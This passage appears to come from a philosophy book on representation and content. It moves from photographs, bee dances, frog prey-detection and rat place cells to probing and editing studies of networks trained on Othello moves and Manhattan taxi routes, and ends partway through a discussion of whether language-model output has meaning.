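Wilson, in *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing*, rejects the assumption that a photograph is just a causal record of what was in front of the camera. She argues that photography has several stages, and that registering light is not yet recording an image. In a digital camera, for example, light produces electric charges in a sensor, but there is no picture to look at until software has set the colour, contrast and sharpness, and choices made by the people who wrote that software affect every picture.

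Scruton could reply that the programmers had no thoughts about the particular man in this photograph. But he also assumes that a representation must express a thought about its subject, and a stuck fuel gauge can be wrong about the fuel level without expressing a thought.

### The camera above the warehouse door

Suppose a security camera films the back door of a warehouse all night, and nobody watches. At 02:10 a man comes out with a box. The camera's clock is an hour slow, so the software stamps the picture 01:10.

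The stored file carries information about what caused it, as tree rings do, and would even if someone had left the camera running by accident. The time on the picture is wrong even if nobody reads it, because the owner uses the clock to give the time. On Dretske's theory, the picture itself can be wrong for a similar reason. The owner installed the camera because its pictures depend on who uses the door, so the pictures have the function of indicating who does. If a fault copied a figure from an earlier frame into this one, the picture would misrepresent the doorway.

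The owner put the camera there so that people could find out what had happened, and the faulty picture would give them a false answer. That is a reason to attribute content to the file, although someone who thinks it only records could call it just a poor recording. Like the surveyor's map in the drawer, the file can have content before anyone uses it, though that content derives from the owner's purpose.

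When a police officer files the footage as evidence, she adds a claim of her own by cutting out forty seconds and labelling them "Suspect leaving with stolen goods, 01:10". The picture doesn't show whether the man paid for the box, or whether he is the suspect or the suspect's twin. Somebody who knows the stock and the suspect has to add that information, because turning a picture into a description requires supplying what the picture leaves out. Even if the picture is accurate, the clip could mislead the court if it ended just before the man carried the box back inside.

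If the officer put the wrong date on the clip, it would be false evidence about another night, but it would still be a recording of this one. People can change what they use the file to represent, but not what the camera recorded. They can even change its direction of fit. If the manager shows new staff footage of a guard locking the door properly and tells them to do the same, the footage is directive, and if a trainee then forgets the bolt, the error is in what the trainee did, not in the footage.

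## Bee dances and place cells

The security camera's pictures have content because its owner installed it for a purpose. Nobody gave a purpose to a honeybee's dance or to the place cells in a rat's brain. Yet bees that follow a dance inside the hive can fly to flowers they have never visited, and a place cell becomes active when the rat is in a particular place. If the dance and the cells have content, it is original, meaning that it does not come from a maker or user. Something other than people's intentions must then determine what they represent and when they are wrong.

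### The dance and the flight

A forager that has found nectar runs in a straight line on the vertical comb, waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer waggle means a greater distance. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the code with two seconds of waggling for 400 metres, which is a round figure and not a measurement. At that rate,

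bearing of food = bearing of sun + angle of run clockwise from vertical

distance in metres = 200 × seconds of waggling.

Suppose the sun is at 150°, roughly south-south-east, and a bee waggles for three seconds at 40° to the right of vertical. The flowers are then 600 m away at 190°, a little west of south. Once the sun has moved to 180°, a bee returning from the same flowers must waggle at 10° to the right. If she waggled at 40° again, she would send the others to 220°, about 310 m from the flowers.

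The same movement therefore has different content at different times of day. Ruth Millikan, whose theory of content relies heavily on the dance, counts the time and place of a dance as parts of the sign. Shea disagrees, because no feature of the dance stands for the time. The bees fly at the danced angle to the sun whatever the hour. He also thinks the dance is less like a sentence than it seems. Angle and duration can vary separately, so bees can respond to a combination that no bee has danced before. But the angle alone would still be right or wrong about the direction, whereas a name alone is not right or wrong about anything.

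Karl von Frisch won a Nobel Prize for discovering this code, but some scientists doubted that other bees used it. Hives are dark and cramped, so bees following a dance do not see the full pattern. A direct flight to the food should have taken about a minute, but according to Live Science's *Dancing Bees Speak in Code*, these bees often took five or ten, and some never arrived. Perhaps the dance merely excited them, and they looked for a scent trail left by the dancer.

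To test this, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, attached transponders to 19 bees that had followed a dance and tracked them by harmonic radar. The bees flew straight to the neighbourhood of the feeder. Time spent searching for it once they got there would explain their late arrival.

For *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005), Menzel, Greggers and colleagues caught bees as they left the hive or the feeder and released them elsewhere. Recruits first flew the course they had learned from the dance. In the worked example, a recruit released 300 m east of the hive would end up 300 m east of the flowers, where no scent trail leads. After searching for a while, the displaced bees flew straight back to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive, so Menzel and colleagues credit them with a map-like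 memory.

### Producer, consumer and past success

A bee's dance correlates with nectar at a certain place, but also with the dancer's recent flight and with warm weather, so correlation alone does not determine its content. According to teleosemantics, the dance's function determines which of these it represents. In Millikan's version, the returning forager is the producer of the representation, the recruits are its consumers, and the content depends mainly on how the recruits respond.

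The three-second dance at 40° leads recruits to fly 600 m on a bearing of 190°. Responses of this kind helped ancestral bees' hives survive and reproduce when there was nectar where the recruits arrived. The descriptive content of the dance is therefore that there is nectar 600 m away at 190°, and its directive content is that the recruits should fly there.

Millikan looks for the least detailed explanation of past success that is still specific to the response. Gravity mattered to every successful flight, but it does not distinguish this dance from the others, so the dance is not about gravity. The dance also means more than that there is nectar somewhere nearby, because that would not explain why recruits do better by flying in different directions after different dances.

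This account allows for error without a malfunction. If a beekeeper removes the feeder while a bee is dancing, her dance is false, although she and the recruits have all done their jobs. A dance can also be true by luck, if the bee dances the wrong angle but happens to send the recruits to a different patch of flowers.

One objection is that content defined this way explains very little. If the content of a dance is whatever condition makes the recruits' response succeed, saying that they succeeded because the dance was true is uninformative. Shea therefore also requires that dances carried information about the location of nectar while selection was shaping the response. We can then explain the recruits' success by their ability to exploit a link between the dance and the flowers.

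Christopher Peacocke raises a different difficulty. He imagines a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, and so runs faster and survives more often. Evolution could apparently favour this mistake. But if the state controls only running, and the speed is the best one for a predator at 30 feet, Shea sees no reason to say that the state represents 20 feet. The case is plausible only if the state has another use, such as aiming a stone at 20 feet. The two uses could then support different contents, and the creature could be wrong by the standard of one of them. Shea thinks such conflicts can arise in people, whose beliefs have many uses, but not in a system with only one route to behaviour.

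### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Some cells in a frog's retina respond when something small and dark moves through a particular part of its view, and their activity makes the frog snap at that spot. If someone flicks a black pellet past, the frog snaps at it. Whether the frog has misrepresented the pellet depends on what the cells' activity represents.

On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when it put food in their stomachs, so the detector activity that triggers the snap represents food. Karen Neander instead looks at how the frog produces that activity. She ties content to what an animal can discriminate, and a frog cannot tell a pellet from a fly. Its detector has not broken down, so on her view it correctly represents something small, dark and moving. She supports this with research into which features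 toads use to pick out prey.

Dretske starts from information, as Neander does, but Shea groups him with Millikan because both tie content to what makes behaviour succeed, as with the jay that learned to avoid monarch butterflies. On Dretske's account, if a frog learned to snap at dark specks because they were food, its state would represent food. This would not be true of a frog born with the habit, because the account requires learning within the animal's own life.

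Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus and the snorfs supports Neander's view. Kimus are imaginary animals that like the red of the setting sun and climb hills to see it. Snorfs hunt kimus in the valleys at dusk, so liking red keeps the kimus alive. If past success determines content, the state that sends them uphill represents an absence of snorfs, even though no living kimu has ever had to recognise a snorf. Most people would say instead that it represents red. Shea suspects that we say this because we picture the kimus as consciously seeing red. He accepts that in a much simpler creature the state represents the direction free of snorfs.

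Shea gives a contrasting example of his own, a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are in pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants, but spawning in a pool outside a pitcher plant would not be a failure. He concludes that the frog represents water and not pitcher plants, even though it recognises the water by the plants.

To work out what the snapping frog represents, Shea looks for something that correlates with the activity of the frog's cells and explains why snapping succeeded. This test rules out a list of the fly species its ancestors ate, because an arbitrary list explains little. The test also makes location part of the content, since different cells aim the tongue at different places. But it does not decide between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*. Shea settles for "something flyish" at a certain place, and argues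 that we should not expect such a simple system to represent anything more precise.

He also argues that the contents Neander assigns explain failure badly. A toad that moves to a place full of small dark moving things that are not food will go hungry, yet by her standard it has represented everything correctly. Neander could reply that the toad goes hungry because it detects small dark things, and here they are not food. That is a good explanation, but it doesn't depend on whether the toad is right or wrong. Shea and Millikan have the better answer if the purpose of attributing content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by error. For describing how the toad recognises prey, *small, dark and moving* is more useful, though we could state the same facts by saying what the toad's detector is sensitive to.

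### A map that a rat learns

The frog's ancestors ate flies for millions of years, but a rat can learn its way around a box that no rat has been in before. Selection may explain this ability, but not why a particular cell stands for the box's top right-hand corner.

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Shea reproduces recordings of 32 of them from one square arena. Each cell fires most when the rat is in a particular patch of the floor, so together the cells accurately indicate where the rat is. Cells for neighbouring places need not be neighbours in the brain, so they do not form a picture of the arena. So far, this is only a correlation between each cell and a place. A rat could use that correlation to learn, for example, that pulling a lever in one corner brings food.

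Place cells for nearby locations also tend to activate one another. When a rat is resting or asleep, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken, and before it sets off, they sometimes fire in the sequence for the route it is about to take. Suppose one sequence reaches the cell for the food in three steps and another in five. A rat that follows whichever sequence finishes first will take the shorter route, provided that the links between cells match the distances on the floor. This is Shea's simplified picture, and in most models the brain searches many routes at once. If something like it is right, the rat exploits a structural correspondence, as the warehouse robot did when it planned its routes from stored numbers.

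Such recordings show that the cells carry information, but, as Baker and colleagues point out, they don't show that the rat uses it. A stronger test would be to activate the cells artificially. Suppose a rat has learned to pull a lever for food in one corner, and experimenters activate the cells for that corner while the rat is somewhere else. If the rat reaches for a lever that isn't there, the cells' activity affects what it does, and we can explain the mistake by saying that the cells misrepresented where the rat was. But the cells might have signalled *food here* rather than a location, since the rat had learned to get food in that corner.

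Place cells are a problem for Millikan's emphasis on consumers. The recruited bees are plainly distinct from the dance, but no separate part of the rat's brain turns one cell's activity into behaviour. While the rat is planning, only the sequence in which the cells fire matters. Shea therefore does without consumers and asks which achievements of the whole animal its internal states help to explain, so he needs an account of what counts as an achievement.

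### Where functions come from

Shea's answer is the task function. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, from different starting points and despite disturbances. Second, there must be a suitable reason why the system produces it, and Shea recognises four such reasons.

- Natural selection favoured the outcome in the system's ancestors. Some male spiders approach a mate that will eat them, which is bad for the spider but has left more offspring.
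- The system learned to produce the outcome from feedback. A child claps, her parent smiles, and she claps again.
- The outcome has helped this particular organism to stay alive, as finding food does.
- Someone designed the system to produce the outcome. A person could use a glow-worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark.

These can conflict. For example, a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a task function from learning, even though the habit doesn't help it survive or have offspring.

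Shea illustrates the account with a trolley that moves along a line. An internal register *r* tracks the trolley's position, another register *t* holds a target, and the wheels turn until *t* − *r* is zero. If *t* is 50 cm, the trolley rolls forward from 20 cm and back from 70 cm, and returns to 50 cm if somebody pushes it away. If there is a charger at 50 cm, reaching that point keeps the trolley running, and so becomes what the trolley is supposed to do. If *r* then reads 10 cm too high, the trolley stops at 40 cm and its battery runs down, and we can explain this by saying that *r* misrepresents the trolley's position. Ramsey's firing pin does not count as a representation, because its movement matches each step from trigger to bullet and there is no further pattern for content to explain.

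A thermostat could have a task function too, since somebody designed it to bring a room to the set temperature and it does so from many starting points. But Shea treats design differently from the other three sources of task functions, because what a designer meant a device to do depends on the designer's thoughts, which already have content. He includes functions based on design because they behave like the others in explanations, but he says they are no part of his explanation of where underived content comes from. He also distinguishes them from cases in which someone decides what a thing represents, as a programmer may decide what a database entry stands for. That content is also derived, but it does not depend on any task the system performs.

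A designed system may acquire further functions, so how it was built does not settle the matter. Shea imagines that the trolley's target is repeatedly reset at random until the trolley stops at a charger, which fixes the target there. Reaching the charger is then a function that comes from learning, even if an engineer built the trolley. It is less clear whether a designed system can also get functions from persistence. Shea's definition limits this source of functions to organisms, yet he lets the trolley acquire a function by keeping itself charged.

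### Swampman

All the sources except design depend on what has happened to a system or its ancestors, and design depends on what somebody planned. Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment removes both history and planning. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man. This duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original and seems to recognise the man's friends. If content requires a history, Swampman has no thoughts about them or anything else, a conclusion many people find absurd.

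Some defenders of teleosemantics accept the conclusion and extend it. Lalor (1998) reports in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* that for Millikan and Neander, Swampman cannot acquire content by learning either, because without an evolutionary history, what he does would not be real learning. Millikan's reason is that generalisations about people hold because people belong to one historical kind, the human species, and Swampman does not belong to it. Shea replies that some generalisations hold of Swampman anyway. If he steps off a cliff, he will fall as a man would, so Millikan has to explain why facts about content should depend on ancestry when facts about falling do not.

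Shea's own reply starts from the idea that content is supposed to explain success and failure. He imagines two monkeys that have just appeared in a swamp. One reliably reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other reliably reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea thinks neither movement is yet a success or a failure, because neither monkey has learned anything, eaten anything or had any ancestors. There is therefore nothing for content to explain, even though we are inclined to say that the second monkey is making a mistake.

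This changes as soon as the monkeys begin to live. The first gets grapes, which keep it alive and reinforce its way of reaching. If an injury later makes it reach to the right, it is making a mistake, perhaps because it misrepresents where the grape is. Shea compares this to memory and friendship. Swampman has no real memories of his supposed friends, but he can soon have real memories of the swamp and make friends of his own.

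The reply is more convincing for a monkey's reaching than for a human's thoughts, and Shea limits it accordingly. He allows that a swamp human might have contentful thoughts from the first moment, because it is conscious or because its mind is much more complex. That is a large concession if the original worry was about Swampman's thoughts, but it doesn't affect the account of dances, frogs and place cells.

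Lalor thinks that even a single act may be enough. Suppose Swampman appears just as the man he duplicates is about to wave away a fly, and both start to move their hands. If there is a fly near Swampman too, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. If there is none, he stops. Lalor argues that once Swampman is tracking the fly, his state is about it, because his contact with the fly now sustains what he is doing. On Shea's account, tracking the fly is not enough. Waving must also have an effect that teaches Swampman to do it again or helps keep him alive, so whether his state can yet be right or wrong about the fly may depend on whether the fly bites.

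## Networks trained on Othello moves and taxi routes

Researchers have found states inside artificial neural networks that correspond to discs on a board or to street corners in Manhattan, though the networks receive only numbered items in order and learn only to predict the next one. A network that learns from records of board games never sees a board. A rat that takes a wrong turn may miss a meal, but the network's mistakes have no such consequence for it.

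### Learning by predicting the next item

A neural network is made up of a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, combines the results and passes them on. The numbers inside the network while it processes an input are called its activations.

The weights start out random. In training, the network receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to each item that could come next. A program then computes the error as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the item that actually came next. If *p* was 5%, the error is 3.0. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If this raises *p* to 10%, the error falls to 2.3. The program repeats this for millions of sequences.

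The network's makers choose the training sequences, the number of layers and the measure of error, but they don't specify what its activations should stand for. Training can preserve any pattern of activations that helps predict the next item.

### Othello without a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on records of the board game Othello. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on a board with rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. All trapped discs then change colour.

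The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies at C4 and turns D4 white. Black can now play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. A person would work this out by looking at the board or imagining it. The network receives only the two moves, "C5, C4", each as a number from 1 to 60. Its input contains no information about colours or flipping, or even about C4 being next to C5.

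Li and colleagues trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. The version trained on random games had an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data.

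### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether the activations carried information about the board. A probe is a simple model that learns from examples to identify some property from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only weights the activations and adds them up.

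Linear probes gave the wrong answer for at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong for only 1.7%, against about 26% for an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these more powerful probes might have computed the board themselves instead of reading a board that the network had computed. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers this concern.

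In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. After "C5, C4" it is Black's turn, so the white disc on D4 is "yours". If Black's next move leaves it white, it becomes "mine", because it is then White's turn. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for linear probes that looked for black and white. The distinction suits the task because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it.

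A probe's score means little without a comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring it between a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

share of the available range = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the list of moves determines the board. For the floor, we could use the 61.8% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues got by always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. The black-or-white probe then covers about 35% of the range from floor to ceiling, and the mine-or-yours probe covers 99%.

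A stricter baseline would assign each disc to the player who placed it and ignore later flips. But Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network's activations which discs the latest move had flipped, with a score of about 97% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

### Changing one square

To test whether the network uses this information, experimenters change the activations directly and see whether the predicted moves change as they should.

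Suppose the network has processed "C5, C4", and an experimenter alters its activations until the probe's output for D4 changes from white to black. On the altered board, Black can now play B4 and F4 but no longer D3. If the network uses the state that the probe reads, its predictions should change in the same way. No legal game leads to this board, because White's first move always leaves at least three white discs and this board has only two.

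Li and colleagues made 1,000 such edits that produced boards reachable through legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable boards. For each edit, they took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board. They counted the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

- For reachable boards, there were 0.12 errors per case after the edit. The network's original predictions would have had 2.68.
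- For unreachable boards, there were 0.06 errors after the edit, and the original predictions would have had 2.59.

Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one example, when they changed a disc at one layer, the next layer changed it back because it still received unedited information about the game.

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to edit the activations. For each square, the probe gives one direction each in activation space for "mine", "yours" and "empty". The edit changes the activations from *x* to *x* + *αd*, where *d* is one of these directions and *α* is the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way led to 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 without the edit. Making an occupied square empty led to 0.02, against 2.73.

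*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes such results to confirm that the board state helps cause the network's predictions. The results are good evidence that the network uses the board state, as Baker and colleagues' strictest standard requires. But the network may not rely on the board state alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves were often present at an earlier layer than the complete board state. Towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves, the network may have a shortcut. Edits to the board state still worked late in the game, though, with 0.112 errors per case.

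### One board or many local rules?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether the result holds for other networks by training seven language models of different designs on Othello. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. Part of their evidence is that they could match one model's features to another's with high accuracy. This makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of one design. But the matching compares models only with one another, and their features could match without corresponding to the board.

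Other researchers question whether the network has anything as unified as a board model. They argue that it works out the state of each square with many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might mark D4 as flipped when the opponent has just played C4 and already has a disc on E4. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, an account of a bachelor's thesis, uses rules of this kind, each for a certain number of discs in a certain direction.

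These rules describe how the network works out the board, and it could still use the result as a board. If sixty-four surveyors each drew one square of a map, the finished sheet would still be a map. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for single units that follow rules, but it also describes the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict legal moves. Relying on local rules does make some errors more likely, because the network may fail in a position that none of its rules covers.

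### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They argued that a network can predict legal moves very well without a coherent model of its surroundings. They imagined a game of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that ignored the grid and chose a column at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns rarely fill up.

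Vafa and colleagues' main test used routes through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-east. They took the end points from real taxi rides but generated the routes by computer. They trained some networks on shortest routes, some on slightly altered shortest routes, and some on random walks. When they asked the networks for directions between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest one 97% of the time.

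Then they added detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. With a 10% chance of a detour at each step, only 8% of the shortest-route network's journeys were valid, and with a 50% chance, none were. The network trained on random walks did much better. With a 50% chance of a detour, 97% of its journeys were valid, though this fell to 74% when the chance was 75%.

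Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions, using real streets where possible and adding new ones only when a route required them. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Occasional slips did not seem to explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with the same proportion of random errors was much closer to the real one.

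### A bad map or a lost traveller?

The misprinted map of the valley was wrong only about Corley, and a walker who found a road closed could still use it to find another route from wherever she was. The shortest-route network was more like a sheet of directions for guests, which is no help after one wrong turn.

But a walker with a good map can also go wrong by misjudging where she is. Someone who reconstructed her map from her route alone could then draw impossible roads, even though her own map had none. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that this happened with the network trained on random walks. They found a distinct pattern of activations inside it for nearly every street corner, and could usually read from these patterns which corner a given turn would lead to.

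They then tested whether the network used the patterns by editing its activations, replacing the current corner's pattern with that of a different corner next to the destination. After the edit, the network next predicted the turn from the new corner to the destination in 93% of 200 trials. It never made this prediction without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they put in a random corner's pattern instead.

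Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to overlapping patterns. The network must distinguish more than 4,500 corners, whose patterns occupy a small part of its activation space. On a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current corner weakens and the network may act on another corner's pattern. The mistake may do no harm if the two corners allow the same turns, and such corners tend to have similar patterns. Otherwise, the network may choose a street that doesn't exist. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct corner throughout a journey, the proportion of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

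This explanation does not work for the shortest-route network. Vafa and colleagues had found that a probe could identify the network's current corner 91% of the time. But when Beckmann and colleagues edited the position in a network of this type, the edit worked in most trials for only 15% of corners, compared with 94% for the random-walk network. A failed edit might mean only that they had not found the pattern the network uses. Still, the failures fit the network's trouble with detours, and an accurate probe does not guarantee a usable map. The network did use another state that indicated the direction of the destination, which may help explain how it did well on ordinary routes with such a poor map.

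### Planets without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions would also learn the force that moves them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them.

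They then trained the network further to predict this force, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formulas were nonsense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. In one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

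The comparison may be a little unfair, because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions may not reveal that mass. But even without knowing the mass, the network could have learned that the force weakens with distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was still unclear.

The result shows that we cannot tell from accurate predictions alone which properties of a planet a network represents. The network may still have represented the orbits. Kepler described planets' paths accurately before anyone knew the law of gravitation, just as a road map can be accurate without explaining why the roads run where they do.

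Vafa and colleagues used a similar test on Othello. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked how the networks labelled other games. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two games that reached the same board. The transformer did so about 70% of the time, no more often than one that had never learned Othello. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves. This suggests that they carry over to a new task something closer to a list of legal moves than to a board.

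### The board, the moves so far or the next move

Suppose the network has just processed "C5, C4", and a probe classifies D4 as "yours". The state the probe reads could have at least three contents: that there is a white disc on D4, that the moves so far leave D4 white, or that D3 is a possible next move.

If the state were only about the next move, the network would not need to distinguish boards that allow the same moves. The probes can distinguish such boards, so the activations carry information about more than the next move. But that information could be present without being part of their content, and the experiment with random labels gives some support to the next-move reading. The taxi network's patterns are also similar for corners that allow the same turns, yet edits show that it uses the differences between corners. A network can therefore tend to group boards by their legal moves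 and still represent the boards.

It is harder to tell whether the activations represent the board or the moves so far. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a family of games in which the same moves can lead to different boards, because each game has its own rules for which moves are legal and how they change the board. If discs never changed colour, for example, "C5, C4" would leave D4 black instead of white. The probes recover the board that Othello's rules produce, so the activations carry more than a list of moves. The edits that produced unreachable boards also suggest that the activations represent the board, since no legal series of moves leads to those boards.

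In a legal game, a white disc is on D4 exactly when the moves so far leave one there, so "there is a white disc on D4" and "the moves and rules put a white disc on D4" are true or false together. They differ only if something goes wrong. Suppose two people play on a real board, and one of them secretly turns over the disc on D4. The transcript doesn't change, and neither do the network's activations. The relevant state is now false if it represents the disc on the table, but still true if it represents what the moves and rules determine. The probes and interventions don't show which of these it represents, and the millions of games that a program generated never involved a physical disc.

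The four questions help show where the networks' content is definite and where it is not. The training data links the activations to a board or a city. Othello's rules determined which moves followed which in the transcripts, and the streets of Manhattan limited the turns in the routes. The consumers within each network are later layers, which use the state of a square or a corner to predict the next move or turn. People may use the predictions too, but the predictions don't have to guide a real taxi.

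An illegal prediction is an error by the standard of the training data. A mistaken internal state can help explain it, but the two don't always occur together. For example, if the taxi network confuses two corners that allow the same turns, its state may be wrong about the taxi's location even though the next direction it predicts is legal.

People's intentions matter in a different way, by determining what a network's input and output are about. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the pairing of each move with a square as a convention. Suppose railway engineers found that sixty levers in a signal box obeyed exactly the same rules as Othello's squares, and used the Othello network to predict which levers could move next. Its input and output would now be about levers. Its activations would not change, and an edit that used to flip D4 would alter the predictions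 as before. The engineers could not choose which predictions followed from the edit, but nothing in the network's training would determine whether the edit had flipped a disc or moved a lever. The taxi network could likewise be reused for another city, provided that every street there matched one in Manhattan.

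## The text that a language model writes

Dennett described a line of thought that had convinced a number of thinkers that no artefact could have original content, though he did not accept it himself and said it was not really an argument. His example was an encyclopedia. The printed volumes plainly have derived content, since they are about things only because people wrote them for other people to use. Suppose we put the encyclopedia into a computer and turn its index into a program that answers questions. We now type a question instead of turning pages, and a newcomer might think she was corresponding with a person. On this line of thought, the computer is still a tool, and what its answers are about still depends on how we use it.

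Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a harder case because they write sentences that nobody has written before. A chatbot runs on a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, much as the Othello network predicts the next move. The people who wrote the encyclopedia's articles meant something by them, but nobody meant anything by a chatbot's new sentence. Its words might still mean something. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, distinguishes what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to, and most of the dispute about chatbots is about what the words refer to.

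### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) develops a version of this view called bibliotechnism. It holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their output must come from what people wrote.

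Copying is the simplest case. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name refers to the poet, and so does the name in every printed copy. Nobody has to supervise the copying. If a page blew into a faulty photocopier, the name in the accidental copies would still refer to him, because a causal chain links those copies to the biographer's words.

A new sentence can lack meaning even if each of its words has such a chain. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words at random from a large body of text. Each word inherits its meaning, but nearly all the program's output is gibberish. Even if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

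A slightly better program replaces the name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". That is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it is meaningful. The name comes from one text and the rest from another. The program reliably keeps the grammar of its input, so the new sentence inherits its structure as well as its words.

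A grammatical sentence can be nonsense, so grammar is not enough in general to give a text meaning. Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Language models nearly always produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if people trained them on gibberish, so their output seems to inherit its intelligibility from the training text. False answers don't count against this, because a sentence like "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible and has to mean something to be false.

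### A name for something new

This account has difficulty explaining names that a model makes up. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the model did the task properly, no text in its training data used that name for him.

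They think the problem is clearer when the model also creates the thing it names. Suppose a model draws two towers out of keyboard characters, one five lines high and the other three. It names them Orrin and Pell and writes, "Orrin is two lines taller than Pell." This seems true, and "Pell is taller than Orrin" would have been false. "Taller" can get its meaning from the training text, but "Orrin" cannot, because the tower did not exist until the model drew it.

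On a standard theory, due to Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something by it. If the model intended "Orrin" to refer to the taller tower, there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. Interpretationists ask whether ascribing these states to a model gives accurate predictions, covers many situations and is easy to use. For example, if we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may write that Lu teaches students and reads French. We can predict this much more easily by ascribing a belief about Lu than by examining the model's weights. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Ascribing beliefs would become useless if the model kept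 contradicting itself about everything. A model can meet these criteria without being conscious.

Someone who thinks that models have no intentions can look for the necessary intention in people. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups.

- **People who rate answers during training.** Their feedback steers a model towards what people want. But models without this stage of training could probably name the towers too.
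- **The model's makers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended its readings in general to stand for temperatures. But one team might build a model as a chatbot, while another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that only the chatbot's new names would mean anything.
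- **The person who writes the prompt.** She may intend the new name to refer to whatever the model goes on to describe. But a random process could produce the same prompt, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
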